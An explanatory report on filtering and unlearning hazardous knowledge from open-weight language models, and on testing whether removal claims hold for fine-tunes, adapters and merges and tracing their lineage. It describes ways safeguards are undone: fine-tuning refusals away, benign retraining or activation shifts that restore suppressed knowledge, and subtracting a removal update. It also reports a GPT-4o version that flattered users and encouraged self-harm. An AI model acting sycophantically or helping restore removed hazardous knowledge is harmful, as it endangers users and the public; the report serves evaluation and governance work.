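# Responsibility for knowledge removal in fine-tunes, merges and adapters built on open-weight models

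## Open-weight models, their derivatives and the removal of knowledge

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Before releasing one, a developer may try to ensure that it lacks certain knowledge, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, the personal details of someone who has asked for their deletion, or the text of copyrighted newspaper articles. The developer then publishes the model with a statement that this knowledge is absent. Other people retrain the model, add components to it or blend it with other models, and publish the results. The developer's statement describes only the original model, and whether it also holds for the later ones depends on how the developer removed the knowledge and what other people changed. Who is responsible for the result is only partly settled.

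### Weights, and what it means to release them

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that the model combines with its input, layer after layer, to predict the next piece of text. To train it, the developer runs text through the model, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating this over trillions of tokens (the words and word fragments into which software splits text). Whatever the model learns is stored in the weights. A fact about a virus is spread over many weights that also serve other facts, so a developer cannot delete it like an entry in a list. Here, a model "knows" something if it can produce the right answer from its weights, without a document to copy from.

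Anyone with a copy of the model file can change it with the same tools the developer used. A company that serves a model through its own website can put filters around it, watch for misuse and ban customers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that whoever runs a downloaded model can switch such filters off and train the model further. Retraining the largest open models takes serious computing power and skill. But a skilled developer with a single machine and free tools can already do a good deal, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. People without those skills can download models that others have modified.

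Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the older version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing that model, existing copies would still work.

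"Open" has a narrower sense here than in "open source". Tse and colleagues note that most of these releases include neither the training data nor the training software. An outsider can alter such a model freely but cannot check what text it was trained on, and so cannot verify a developer's statement about that text.

### Four kinds of derivative

A derivative is any model made by changing or combining released weights, and the model it came from is its base model. Hugging Face is the best-known site for sharing models. Its documentation for model description pages, *Model Cards*, lists four types of derivative: fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies.

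Someone makes a fine-tune by training a released model further on a smaller collection of text, such as medical notes or customer-service chats. Any of the weights can change, usually slightly. The result is a complete new file, as large as the original.

An adapter leaves the original model file unchanged. Its maker freezes the base model's weights and trains a small set of additions, which the user's software loads on top. In the usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), each addition to a table of weights is the product of two much thinner tables. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-16 adapter stores about 131,000 numbers, while the full table has 16.8 million. An adapter will load on any model whose tables have the same shape, even if its maker trained it on a different one.

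*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines merging as combining the parameters of several models into one without additional training. In the simplest version, each weight of the new model is the average of the matching weights in the original models. This works well mainly when the models were fine-tuned from the same base, because their weights stay close together and matching weights still have similar functions. Plain averaging of two networks trained separately from scratch typically produces a model that performs very badly.

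A compressed copy is the same model at lower precision. The common method, quantization, rounds every weight to fit in fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits it needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop.

People also combine these steps. Someone can fold an adapter permanently into its base model, average the result with someone else's fine-tune and upload a compressed copy. A derivative's lineage is the record of the models it came from and the kinds of changes that produced it. On a hub with many models, that record can be long and incomplete.

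### Filtering and unlearning

A developer who wants a model to lack certain knowledge can keep the relevant material out of the training data, or train on everything and then try to remove the knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-documented case of filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to exclude biology relevant to biological weapons. A keyword search flagged every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. A small text classifier could then restore those it classed as harmless, but the strictest version removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge.

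In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, a company that releases open-weight models, hypothesizes that filtering training documents can work in biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of particular experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions worked, and a model learns these from particular documents. The company calls this an open question, and a model that reasons well enough might still re-derive what the filter removed. Filters can also fail. Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation that found the filtering applied to gpt-oss ineffective, and they suspect that success depends a good deal on implementation details that developers seldom publish.

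Filtering has a large practical drawback: it has to happen before training. A developer who later learns of a problem or receives a deletion request would have to retrain the model from scratch. Unlearning is an attempt to avoid that retraining. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the target of unlearning as a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch on the same data minus the part to forget. The closer the two models' answers are on all questions, not only those about the removed data, the better the unlearning.

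Many methods aim at this by running training backwards. Ordinary training makes a text more likely under the model, and gradient ascent makes it less likely, one nudge at a time. Left to itself this soon damages everything else the model can do, so developers usually add a second term that holds performance steady on a set of texts to retain:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The number λ sets how much weight the retained material gets. Other methods target the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, rather than the answers themselves. They push the activations associated with the forbidden topic towards random values, so that the later layers receive no useful information about it.

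Refusal training is different from knowledge removal. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may still contain a great deal of knowledge about them, and a user who bypasses the refusal can get it. Removal is meant to keep that knowledge unavailable even then. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the filtering experiment, gives the example that a model without knowledge of how to build a bomb is unlikely to help someone build one, even if it never refuses.

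### Absent or only suppressed

When data filtering works, the knowledge is absent from the weights because the model never learned it. Unlearning may remove the knowledge or only suppress it, leaving it in the weights but keeping it out of the output. Absent and suppressed knowledge can produce the same results on a question-and-answer test, but the difference appears when someone changes the weights, which can undo the suppression.

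The clearest evidence comes from further training on harmless text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tunes unlearned models on data that has no overlap with the forgotten material, and the forgotten material tends to come back. The return of removed knowledge through further training is called relearning, though the word is a little misleading in such cases. Harmless text cannot teach a model facts that are not in the text, so if the answers return, the weights must have held something close to them all along.

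O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the dangerous biology, and the models' scores on the biology questions did not improve. The same fine-tuning quickly undid the protection from circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

Unlearned facts have also been recovered without retraining. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes doing this by shifting a model's activations along a single computed direction while it answers. The researchers computed that direction from reshuffled material that left out the forgotten facts, so they were not reintroducing the answers. Shifting along random directions recovered much less.

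Some unlearning methods are intended to delete knowledge, and others only to block it. Ren and colleagues classify methods by this intention, but report a growing body of findings that many methods intended to delete knowledge behave like those that block it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes unlearning as a way to "suppress" capabilities. Someone who reads "we unlearned it" should therefore assume suppression until the developer shows otherwise, although this evidence doesn't prove that unlearning can never delete knowledge.

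Ren and colleagues argue that whether knowledge must be deleted or only suppressed depends on the purpose. Data-protection law may require deletion, while for harmful knowledge it may be enough that the model does not reveal it. That seems right for a model that stays on its developer's own computers. The argument is much weaker for open weights, because people often download them to modify them, and a modification can make the model reveal the knowledge again.

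Filtering knowledge out of the training data has limits too. A modifier can train a filtered model on the missing material, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it. But in both cases someone has to bring the knowledge from outside, whereas a person who has never heard of the removed topic can accidentally restore knowledge that was only suppressed.

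### The parties

The original developer trained the model and is usually the only party that knows what went into it. A modifier is anyone who changes a released model without acting for the developer, whether a company with a research staff or one person with a rented graphics card. A modifier whose change is large enough can become the "provider" of a model under the EU AI Act, with duties of its own. The hub, such as Hugging Face or its Chinese counterpart ModelScope, stores the files and their descriptions. It can remove a file from its own site but can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. The company that builds a product on a derivative may never have trained anything, but it is often the only party that deals with the public, and it can put filters and monitoring back around the model.

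The developer of an open-weight model cannot observe what people do with downloaded copies, and the modifier cannot inspect the training data. A company that builds a product on the modified model may know nothing beyond the model card, the description page that comes with the files. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 500 widely downloaded models in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* and concluded that model cards can pass on information but cannot divide responsibility between those who made a model and those who build on it. Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful ends. Cases where nobody intends harm are probably more common but get less attention.

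### An invented example

The developer, people and models in this example are invented. A developer trains a model, M0, with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text, and releases the weights. The developer later applies unlearning to M0 to remove pathogen knowledge, and releases the result as M1. M1 comes with a removal claim, a statement that this named model lacks the specified knowledge, as shown by stated tests. The removal update is the difference between each weight in M1 and the corresponding weight in M0, so it contains every change the unlearning made.

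Three people then go to work, none of whom has any interest in pathogens.

- One fine-tunes M1 on text of her own and publishes the new model.
- Another publishes an adapter that he trained on M0. Users find that it loads on M1 as well, and they run it there. The combination exists only on their machines, and nobody has published it as a model.
- A third averages the weights of M1 with those of a fine-tune of M0, which never went through the unlearning, and publishes the merge.

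Someone who wanted the pathogen knowledge would not bother with any of these, because M0 can still be downloaded. The risk is to people who rely on the claim. A company looking for a model for a school biology tutor might choose the fine-tune because its page says that it comes from M1, and might never test it itself.

Is the removal claim still true of the fine-tune, of M1 with the adapter loaded, and of the merge? If it is false for any of them, who is responsible?

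## Reading the original removal claim and testing a derivative against it

Answering either question requires knowing exactly what the developer of M1 claimed. A stranger couldn't test the claim "We removed pathogen knowledge from this model" without also knowing which file the developer means, what counts as pathogen knowledge, and how anyone established that it was gone.

### The five parts of a removal claim

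A claim that an outsider can test has five parts:

1. The exact checkpoint, meaning one saved state of the model's weights. Developers sometimes upload new files under an old name, so the name alone is not enough. The claim should also give the revision (the hub's identifier for one version of the files) and a file hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if even one weight changes.
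2. The knowledge covered. "Pathogens" could mean all of microbiology or only methods for making a virus spread.
3. The tests used and the scores, preferably next to the scores of a model that kept the knowledge.
4. The further training that the removal withstood: what text, how much of it, and with what settings.
5. Any statement about modified versions.

Suppose the developer of M1 gives a file hash, defines the removed knowledge as the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public biology test, and reports that M1 answers 26 per cent of its questions correctly. M0 answers 65 per cent correctly, and blind guessing would get 25 per cent. This claim is good but incomplete, because it leaves out further training and modified versions, the two parts that someone judging a derivative needs most.

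### What developers have published

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models. OpenAI filtered their training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using a filter it had built for GPT-4o. The card gives the models' names and file sizes, but not a hash or the amount of text the filter removed.

The tests in the card measure danger rather than missing knowledge. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b stayed below the "High" level of biological capability defined in its internal rules, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. But OpenAI also reports that the model, when pushed to its limits, shows "notable strength" in answering written questions about biology and harm scenarios. The card therefore supports the claim that gpt-oss-120b is below a danger threshold, but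 not that it lacks dangerous biology knowledge. A modifier who writes "hazardous biology removed" on the page of a gpt-oss fine-tune has claimed more than OpenAI did.

OpenAI did much more than most developers to test further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) note that developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated harm from how often the released version refuses unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would retrain it first. So the team trained gpt-oss-120b as such an attacker might, to comply with unsafe requests, search the web and solve specialist biology problems. They assumed a computing budget in the millions of dollars and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it text to imitate. On three of four biology benchmarks, the retrained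 model scored lower than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had already placed below High. On the fourth, it scored one point higher.

The team ran these tests only on the larger of the two models, using a near-final checkpoint rather than the released one. They also left out the attack that matters most for a filtered model, which is training it on the documents the filter removed. They list this omission among the reasons their study may have understated what an attacker could achieve.

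Wallace and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about the filter. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half, which it had not done for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. After the same training against refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology tests. The team suggest that an attacker may therefore not gain much quickly by adding biology text back. But the result also suggests that the filtering removed little that these tests can detect, which fits the evaluation that Casper and colleagues cite. Both interpretations are uncertain because the two models probably differ in many other ways.

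OpenAI warns that attackers could fine-tune its open-weight models, that it could not then revoke access, and that companies building on the models may need to add their own safeguards. The warning is fair, but anyone who modifies the models still has to work out which changes call for a new test.

Other recent releases come with narrower or different claims. Google DeepMind states in its 2026 model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, that automated techniques filtered out "certain personal information and other sensitive data". The card's safety results concern policies on content such as hate speech and dangerous instructions, and don't measure whether the model can still produce the personal information. It can also be hard to identify the exact model. In its summary of training data for the EU, Google (2026) gives the versioned model name as "The Gemma 4 family of models", which covers at least five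 models of different sizes. That may be enough for describing training data, but a removal test on one of these models would not show whether the others would pass.

Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026 and reported that it refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cybersecurity requests, averaged over prompts from three public test sets. This figure measures refusal, so it is not evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to comply. Mistral advertises the model's skill at finding and reproducing software vulnerabilities. Refusal is also easy to train away. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to refuse almost no unsafe requests while keeping its general ability.

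The Large 4 release shows why the checkpoint matters. Mistral trained the model for three more weeks between its public preview and the release of the weights, and its score on one coding benchmark rose from 28 to 41 per cent. The company rightly measured refusals again for the new version. Anyone who relied on the preview's results would have had results for a noticeably different model with the same name.

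When Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it promoted the option to customize the model with the customer's own data. Developers who invite modification have even more reason to state what their safety results mean for a modified copy. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes Amazon's use of WMDP for a model that it did not release as open weights. Outside reviewers agreed that Nova was safe to release with refusal training, content filters and continuous monitoring in place, but someone who downloads a model's weights gets only the refusal training.

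Researchers have come closer than companies to supplying all five parts. O'Brien and colleagues released named checkpoints, including an unfiltered model trained in the same way, and described their filter in detail. They tested on WMDP-Bio and reported that the filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on text related to biological threats. In 2025 they also complained that none of the companies reporting safety filtering had described how it worked, how much it removed, or how it affected the model's abilities. The commercial releases above usually include a topic and some kind of test. They most often lack a file hash, a test of the removal itself, the amount of further training it withstood, and a usable statement about modified versions.

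### Why a claim covers only one checkpoint

A test result describes only the weights that someone tested. M1 scored 26 per cent, but a derivative has weights that its modifier has changed, so its score cannot be inferred from M1's score alone.

The original removal claim is some evidence about a light fine-tune, since small changes usually alter little, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on the removed knowledge. The unlearning that turned M0 into M1 may have been a small change too, and it took the score from 65 to 26. If u is the removal update, then θ₁ − u = θ₀, the weights of M0. So at least one change to M1 brings back everything, and anyone with both files can make it by subtraction.

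So no developer can truthfully promise that every derivative of an unlearned model will lack the knowledge. The same goes for filtered models, although there the modifier has no update to subtract and has to supply the missing material. What a developer can honestly claim is resistance up to a stated training budget. If the tests bore it out, the developer of M1 could write:

> M1 (revision and hash below) scored 26 per cent on WMDP-Bio, compared with 65 per cent for M0. We fine-tuned M1 on general English text and on virology papers, up to 50 million tokens of each, with the settings listed. No run scored above 30 per cent. We did not test adapters or merges, and any modified version needs retesting.

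O'Brien and colleagues call this property resistance rather than robustness because they don't expect filtering to hold against an arbitrary amount of good data. Even this limited claim covers only the training runs the developer tried. Someone who finds a better learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) might need a tenth of the text. The kind of text matters as much as the amount, since training on 50 million tokens of recipes is a very different test from training on 50 million tokens of virology papers. A limit measured in training tokens doesn't help with a merge, because averaging two files uses none.

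### Setting up the test

Someone who wants to know whether the removal claim holds for a derivative therefore has to test it. For biology, the usual choice is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. According to O'Brien and colleagues, subject experts wrote its four-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. The questions cover six topics, and one asks about the difficulty of producing a genetic system for a large virus.

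The tester runs M0, M1 and the derivative on the same questions, using the same prompts and software. The removal claim holds for the derivative only if its score matches M1's. M0's score indicates how high the derivative's score would go if all the knowledge came back. A filtered model may have no M0, in which case the tester has to use another model of similar size and general ability. This substitution has the weakness already shown by the comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini.

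The test should use the version people will actually run, which is M1 with the adapter loaded for an adapter, and the compressed file for a compressed copy. Web search should be off. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their biology model's gains to its browsing tool and to its no longer refusing requests, neither of which adds knowledge to the weights.

Refusals can hide knowledge. The released gpt-oss scored zero on OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats because it refused them all. After OpenAI trained it to comply, it did better than the human expert baseline. Multiple-choice tests largely avoid this problem if the tester counts whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, because a written refusal then can't affect the score.

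The tester also needs a test of unrelated knowledge, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Suppose the derivative gets 27 per cent on both WMDP-Bio and MMLU, and M1 gets 60 per cent on MMLU. Then the derivative is broken, and its low biology score is not evidence of removal.

Because WMDP-Bio is public, both high and low scores on it can mislead. Wallace and colleagues trained on its questions in their simulated attack. A modifier who gathers biology quizzes for a school tutor might include them without noticing, and the derivative would then score well partly because the answers were in its training data. A developer can also fit the removal too closely to the test. O'Brien and colleagues drew up their list of blocked terms from WMDP's collection of papers, and the test questions came from the same kind of papers. A low score is then good evidence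 that the model lacks this material but weaker evidence about neighbouring subjects. A second, unpublished set of questions written by someone else helps with both problems.

### What scores of 27, 32 and 45 per cent show

The public WMDP-Bio set has 1,273 questions, which O'Brien and colleagues give as about 1,200. A model that guesses blindly will get 25 per cent right on average, but luck will move its score a little. The standard error, the usual measure of that movement, is

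√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,273) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

About 95 per cent of blind guessers will score between 22.6 and 27.4 per cent, which is within 1.96 standard errors (2.4 points) of the 25 per cent average. With 1,200 questions the margin would be almost the same.

It also helps to turn a score into a rough estimate of how many answers the model knows. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, then

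score = k + (1 − k) / 4, so k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75.

Real models have partial knowledge and can rule out implausible options, so k is only a guide. The table shows both calculations for M1, M0 and three possible scores for the woman's fine-tune of M1.

| Model | Score | Correct answers | 95 per cent range | Estimated share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 26% | 331 | 23.6–28.4% | 1% |
| Fine-tune, low result | 27% | 344 | 24.6–29.4% | 3% |
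| Fine-tune, middle result | 32% | 407 | 29.4–34.6% | 9% |
| Fine-tune, high result | 45% | 573 | 42.3–47.7% | 27% |
| M0 | 65% | 827 | 62.4–67.6% | 53% |

A score of 27 per cent is within the range for guessing and close to M1's own score, so the test shows no sign that the knowledge came back. Some of it may still have returned. If the fine-tune's true score were 29.4 per cent, the top of the margin of error, it could answer almost 6 per cent of the questions, or about 75, without guessing.

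A score of 32 per cent can't plausibly be put down to luck, because random guessing would score that high less than once in ten million attempts. But the model may not be relying on knowledge of pathogens. Multiple-choice tests often contain shortcuts, for instance if the correct option tends to be the longest. To address this, O'Brien and colleagues prepared a subset of questions meant to resist shortcuts, and another in which the model has to complete a statement.

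M1 is a useful comparison because it faced the same questions with the same shortcuts and still got only 26 per cent. It is best to compare the two models question by question. If the fine-tune is right and M1 wrong on 210 questions, and the reverse is true on 134, the difference is 76. If the models were equally good, those 344 disagreements would split about evenly, and the difference would have a standard error of √344, or about 18.5. A difference of 76 is about four times that, so the fine-tune really is better at this test than M1. The tester should then read some written answers to see whether the fine-tune can explain the biology or only pick the right letter.

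An overall score of 32 per cent can also result from nearly full knowledge of one topic, which is far more worrying than a little knowledge spread over all six. Suppose 200 of the questions belong to one topic, and the fine-tune gets 70 per cent of them right while guessing at the other 1,073. It would get about 408 right in total, which is again 32 per cent. Separate scores for each topic would distinguish the two cases, although the margin of error for 200 questions grows to 6 points.

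The fine-tune's score of 45 per cent is 20 points above guessing, and M0 is 40 points above it, so half of the gap has closed. For practical purposes, the removal claim is false for this derivative, and the company choosing a biology tutor should not rely on it. We can't tell from the score how this happened. The fine-tuning may have uncovered knowledge that was still in M1, or the modifier's text may have contained biology or the test questions themselves.

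Anyone who tests many models should expect some false alarms. If a hub tested 200 derivatives that all guessed at random, about five would score above 27.4 per cent by chance. A score just above that threshold is a reason to test the model again with other questions, but hardly enough to accuse anyone.

### Separating suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge

A score of 27 per cent could mean that the knowledge is absent or only suppressed. To find out which, the tester briefly fine-tunes a copy of the derivative on text unrelated to biology and then repeats the test. A large rise in the score suggests that the knowledge was suppressed.

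O'Brien and colleagues note that there is no standard benchmark for this sort of tampering, so a tester has to choose a recipe and publish it. One reasonable choice is 500 steps on encyclopaedia articles, with 16 passages of 512 tokens per step, or about 4 million tokens in all. If the recipe is too gentle, every model will look clean. A tester can check for this with the models that O'Brien and colleagues released. A good recipe should bring the biology scores back up in their circuit-broken model and leave the scores of their filtered models near chance. The right settings may still differ for a model of another size or design, so it is sensible to try several learning rates and report the highest score.

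If the woman's fine-tune goes from 27 to 45 per cent after this treatment while its MMLU score stays at 60, the pathogen knowledge was only suppressed. If the MMLU score also jumped, say from 30 to 60, the result would be much harder to interpret, because the earlier training might have damaged the model's ability to answer any test and the new training might just have repaired that ability.

If the score stays at 27 per cent, that is evidence that the knowledge is absent. The harder the tester tried to recover it, the stronger the evidence. Other methods can sometimes find knowledge that fine-tuning misses, such as the shift in activations that recovered unlearned facts in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. A further run on virology papers is worth doing to measure how much training someone would need to restore the knowledge on purpose. It can't show whether the knowledge was suppressed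 or absent, because the papers themselves teach biology.

The tester should give M1 the same treatment as the derivative. If M1's score also rises from 26 to about 45 per cent, the weakness was already in the file the developer released, and almost any modifier could have exposed it. If M1 stays near 26 while the derivative's score rises, the more likely cause is something the modifier did, including her choice of training text and any other model she combined with it.

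## Tracing a derivative back to its base models

Comparing a derivative's scores with those of M1 and M0 only makes sense if the derivative came from one of them. Usually the only evidence of that is what the uploader wrote on the model's page. Anyone who has the model file can compare its weights with those of suspected parents, and someone who can only send it questions through a chatbot can compare its answers with those of the suspected parents.

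### What the uploader declares

A model page on Hugging Face begins with metadata, which consists of short labelled entries that software can read. In the `base_model` entry, the uploader names the model this one came from by its hub identifier (an account name followed by a model name). For a merge, the uploader lists two or more models. An optional entry, `base_model_relation`, gives the type of change: finetune, adapter, merge or quantized. If the uploader leaves it out, the hub infers the type, though Hugging Face's documentation doesn't explain how.

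Careful uploaders of the three invented derivatives would write:

```
# The fine-tune of M1
base_model: dev/M1
base_model_relation: finetune

# The adapter trained on M0
base_model: dev/M0
base_model_relation: adapter

# The merge of M1 with a fine-tune of M0
base_model:
- dev/M1
- someone/M0-chat
base_model_relation: merge
```

All three entries are correct, but two leave out something important. The adapter's users run it on M1, and no page records that combination. The merge's entry doesn't mention M0, so a reader has to open the M0-chat page to find out that half of the merge never went through the unlearning.

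The hub builds its "model tree" from these entries. The derivative's page shows its declared base, and users can look up every model with a given declared base, sorted by type. The link depends entirely on the derivative's uploader, and the documentation describes no step at which the base model's developer confirms it.

One such family descends from IBM's language model Granite 3.1. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted 147 models in this family over five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct children, of which five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantized copies. Only two of the fine-tunes had children. A merge has several parents, so a family that includes merges is not strictly a tree.

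The four types describe the operation, not its purpose. M1 would appear as a "finetune" of M0 because there is no type for unlearning. A March 2025 metadata table on Hugging Face lists QwQ-32B-abliterated, whose tags include "uncensored", as a finetune of QwQ-32B. Meta's ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 has the same label. A reader of the tree can't tell from the label whether a modifier added a skill, removed knowledge or stripped out refusals.

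The documented metadata fields also do not include one for a removal claim. The closest is the field for evaluation results, where M1's developer could enter the model's 26 per cent score on WMDP-Bio and a link to the source. The rest of the claim would have to go in the model card's free text. Whoever uploads a derivative decides whether to include any of this on its page.

### How complete the record is

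Laufer and colleagues collected metadata for all 1.86 million models listed on the hub at the time of their study, then downloaded every model card. They built the family trees from the links that uploaders declared, so the trees omit any derivative whose uploader declared no link.

Most uploaders do not declare a base model. Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, a Hugging Face page for browsing links between models and their bases, lists a declared base for 336,632 of 886,925 models, or 38 per cent. The page is undated, and its total is less than half the number Laufer and colleagues found, so the count is either old or partial. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) puts the share lower, at under 30 per cent of more than 1.5 million models.

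These figures make the record look somewhat worse than it is, because a model trained from scratch has no parent to declare. But an original model and an undeclared derivative can look the same in the metadata. The March 2025 table lists no base model for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had about 2 million downloads, even though its name suggests it belongs to the Qwen family.

The text of a model's card often doesn't identify its parent either. For *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) examined over 800,000 models, using a language model to read the cards. About 36 per cent of the models had no card, and about 60 per cent had either no card or one with no useful information about origins. The remaining cards often named only the foundation model at the top of the family. After reading 500 cards themselves, the researchers estimated that fewer than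 half of the remaining cards identified the actual parent, which means that roughly one model in five had a card that did so.

Published estimates of the share of models without cards vary widely. Laufer and colleagues found that 33 per cent had none, while the atlas paper gives both "over 50%" and "over 60%". The "over 60%" figure probably also counts models with uninformative cards, since the paper cites the 2024 analysis as one of its sources for that figure.

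### What changes down a lineage

Even when links are declared, information gets lost between parent and child. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parents and children across 320,065 declared links and found that 15 per cent, or about 48,000, had different licences. The changes tended to be from restrictive or commercial licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it forbids certain uses. Children of Gemma-licensed models that changed licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms.

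Some of these changes may be legitimate, and the study didn't check them individually. About one uploader in seven changed the licence, even though it is a single word in the metadata and has legal force. A removal claim is probably lost more often, because it is a paragraph of free text that few people have any reason to copy. If the licence changed at the same rate at every step and never changed back, fewer than half of the models five steps down would still have the original one. Horwitz and colleagues found that just over 5 per cent of language models are at least five steps from the top of their family.

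Laufer and colleagues also report that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of some 5,000 characters. About 30 per cent of derivatives have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". An automatic card could easily leave out a removal claim. Copying M1's card in full would be worse, because the page would then give M1's test score for weights that nobody had tested.

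### Where the record fails

| Failure | How it shows | Effect on the removal claim |
|---|---|---|
| No declared parent | The field is empty, but the name, card or weights suggest a parent | Nobody can tell which claim applies, if any |
| Wrong parent | The size or design doesn't fit the declared base, or the weights match another model better | Breaks it if the page declares M1 for a model made from M0 |
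| No revision | The base model's file history shows a change of weights | Breaks it if the derivative came from a version before the unlearning |
| Deleted parent | The link leads nowhere | The claim may still be true, but M1 may no longer be available for comparison |
| Intermediate merge | The only declared parent is itself a merge | Breaks it if any model in the merge skipped the unlearning |

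A wrong entry can be an honest mistake. The March 2025 table lists CogView4-6B, an image generator, as a finetune of the language model GLM-4-9B. Fine-tuning can't turn a 9-billion-parameter language model into a 6-billion-parameter image generator, so the uploader more likely meant that one is a component of the other. The direction of the mistake matters for a removal claim. Someone who declares M1 as the base of a model made from M0 gives users a false assurance, while the reverse mistake only loses the benefit of the claim.

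The `base_model` entry takes a model's identifier, and the documented examples contain no revision. The omission is easy to overlook because the card can still be accurate. If the developer had uploaded the unlearned weights under the name M0 instead of publishing them as M1, a fine-tune from the week before and one from the week after would have identical entries, though only the second came from the unlearned model. The uploader can prevent this ambiguity by writing the revision and file hash in the card.

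Deletion of parent models is fairly common. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 models that others had used as a source, and 1,612 of them, almost 5 per cent, were no longer on the hub. Removing Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, broke 3,038 references. Deleting a parent doesn't change the derivative's weights, but it can remove both the card that contained the claim and the file needed to check it.

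A hidden merge is the hardest failure to spot. If a fourth person fine-tunes the merge of M1 and M0-chat and correctly declares the merge as the only parent, neither M0 nor M0-chat appears on the new page. The reader has to follow every branch upwards until it ends, and should treat the claim as broken if any branch reaches M0 without passing through M1. If the merge's page has disappeared, or its maker listed only M1, the reader can't find the problem from the declared record.

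### Measuring the distance between weights

Since fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, two models from the same family tend to be much closer than two unrelated models of the same design, whose training started from different random numbers. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen turned this into a method called MoTHer, which reconstructs a family from its files alone:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of models. For each table of weights, subtract one model's numbers from the other's, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Then average the results over all the tables.
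2. Group the models that are close together. Each group is a separate family.
3. Work out which model in each pair came first, since the distance from parent to child is the same as from child to parent. MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. In their experiments it rose during broad initial training and fell during specialised fine-tuning, so among fine-tuned relatives the higher value suggests the parent.
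4. Choose the set of parent–child links that connects the whole family with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for each link that conflicts with the kurtosis.

An adapter folded into a base model leaves a more distinctive trace than ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less regularly. With a rank-16 adapter, the difference between the new model and its base has a rank of at most 16 in every weight matrix. For models with folded-in adapters, MoTHer uses the rank of the difference instead of the distance.

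The team tested MoTHer mainly on image-recognition models that they had fine-tuned themselves, in sets of 105. A link counted as correct only if both the pair and the direction were right. MoTHer recovered every link when the models used adapters of varying rank, and 94 per cent when they used full fine-tuning. For a mixture of adapters and full fine-tuning, the paper gives 83 per cent in one place and 90 in another. The team made the task easier by telling the method how many families there were and which kind of training each model had undergone.

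The method did much worse on models that other people had uploaded. In 2025, Horwitz and colleagues tested it on three families from Hugging Face, and it found the right parent for 33 per cent of models in a Qwen family, 19 per cent in a Llama family and 51 per cent in a Stable Diffusion family. Real repositories contain many exact duplicates, quantized copies and near-identical runs with slightly different settings, and a model's closest neighbour is often a sibling rather than its parent.

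Their newer method combines distances with simple rules drawn from the documented part of the hub. Parents were uploaded before their children in 99.7 per cent of known pairs, and 99.4 per cent of quantized models had no children. With these and a few other rules, accuracy rose to between 79 and 85 per cent. The rule about quantized copies mattered most for the Llama family, where accuracy fell from 80 to 37 per cent without it.

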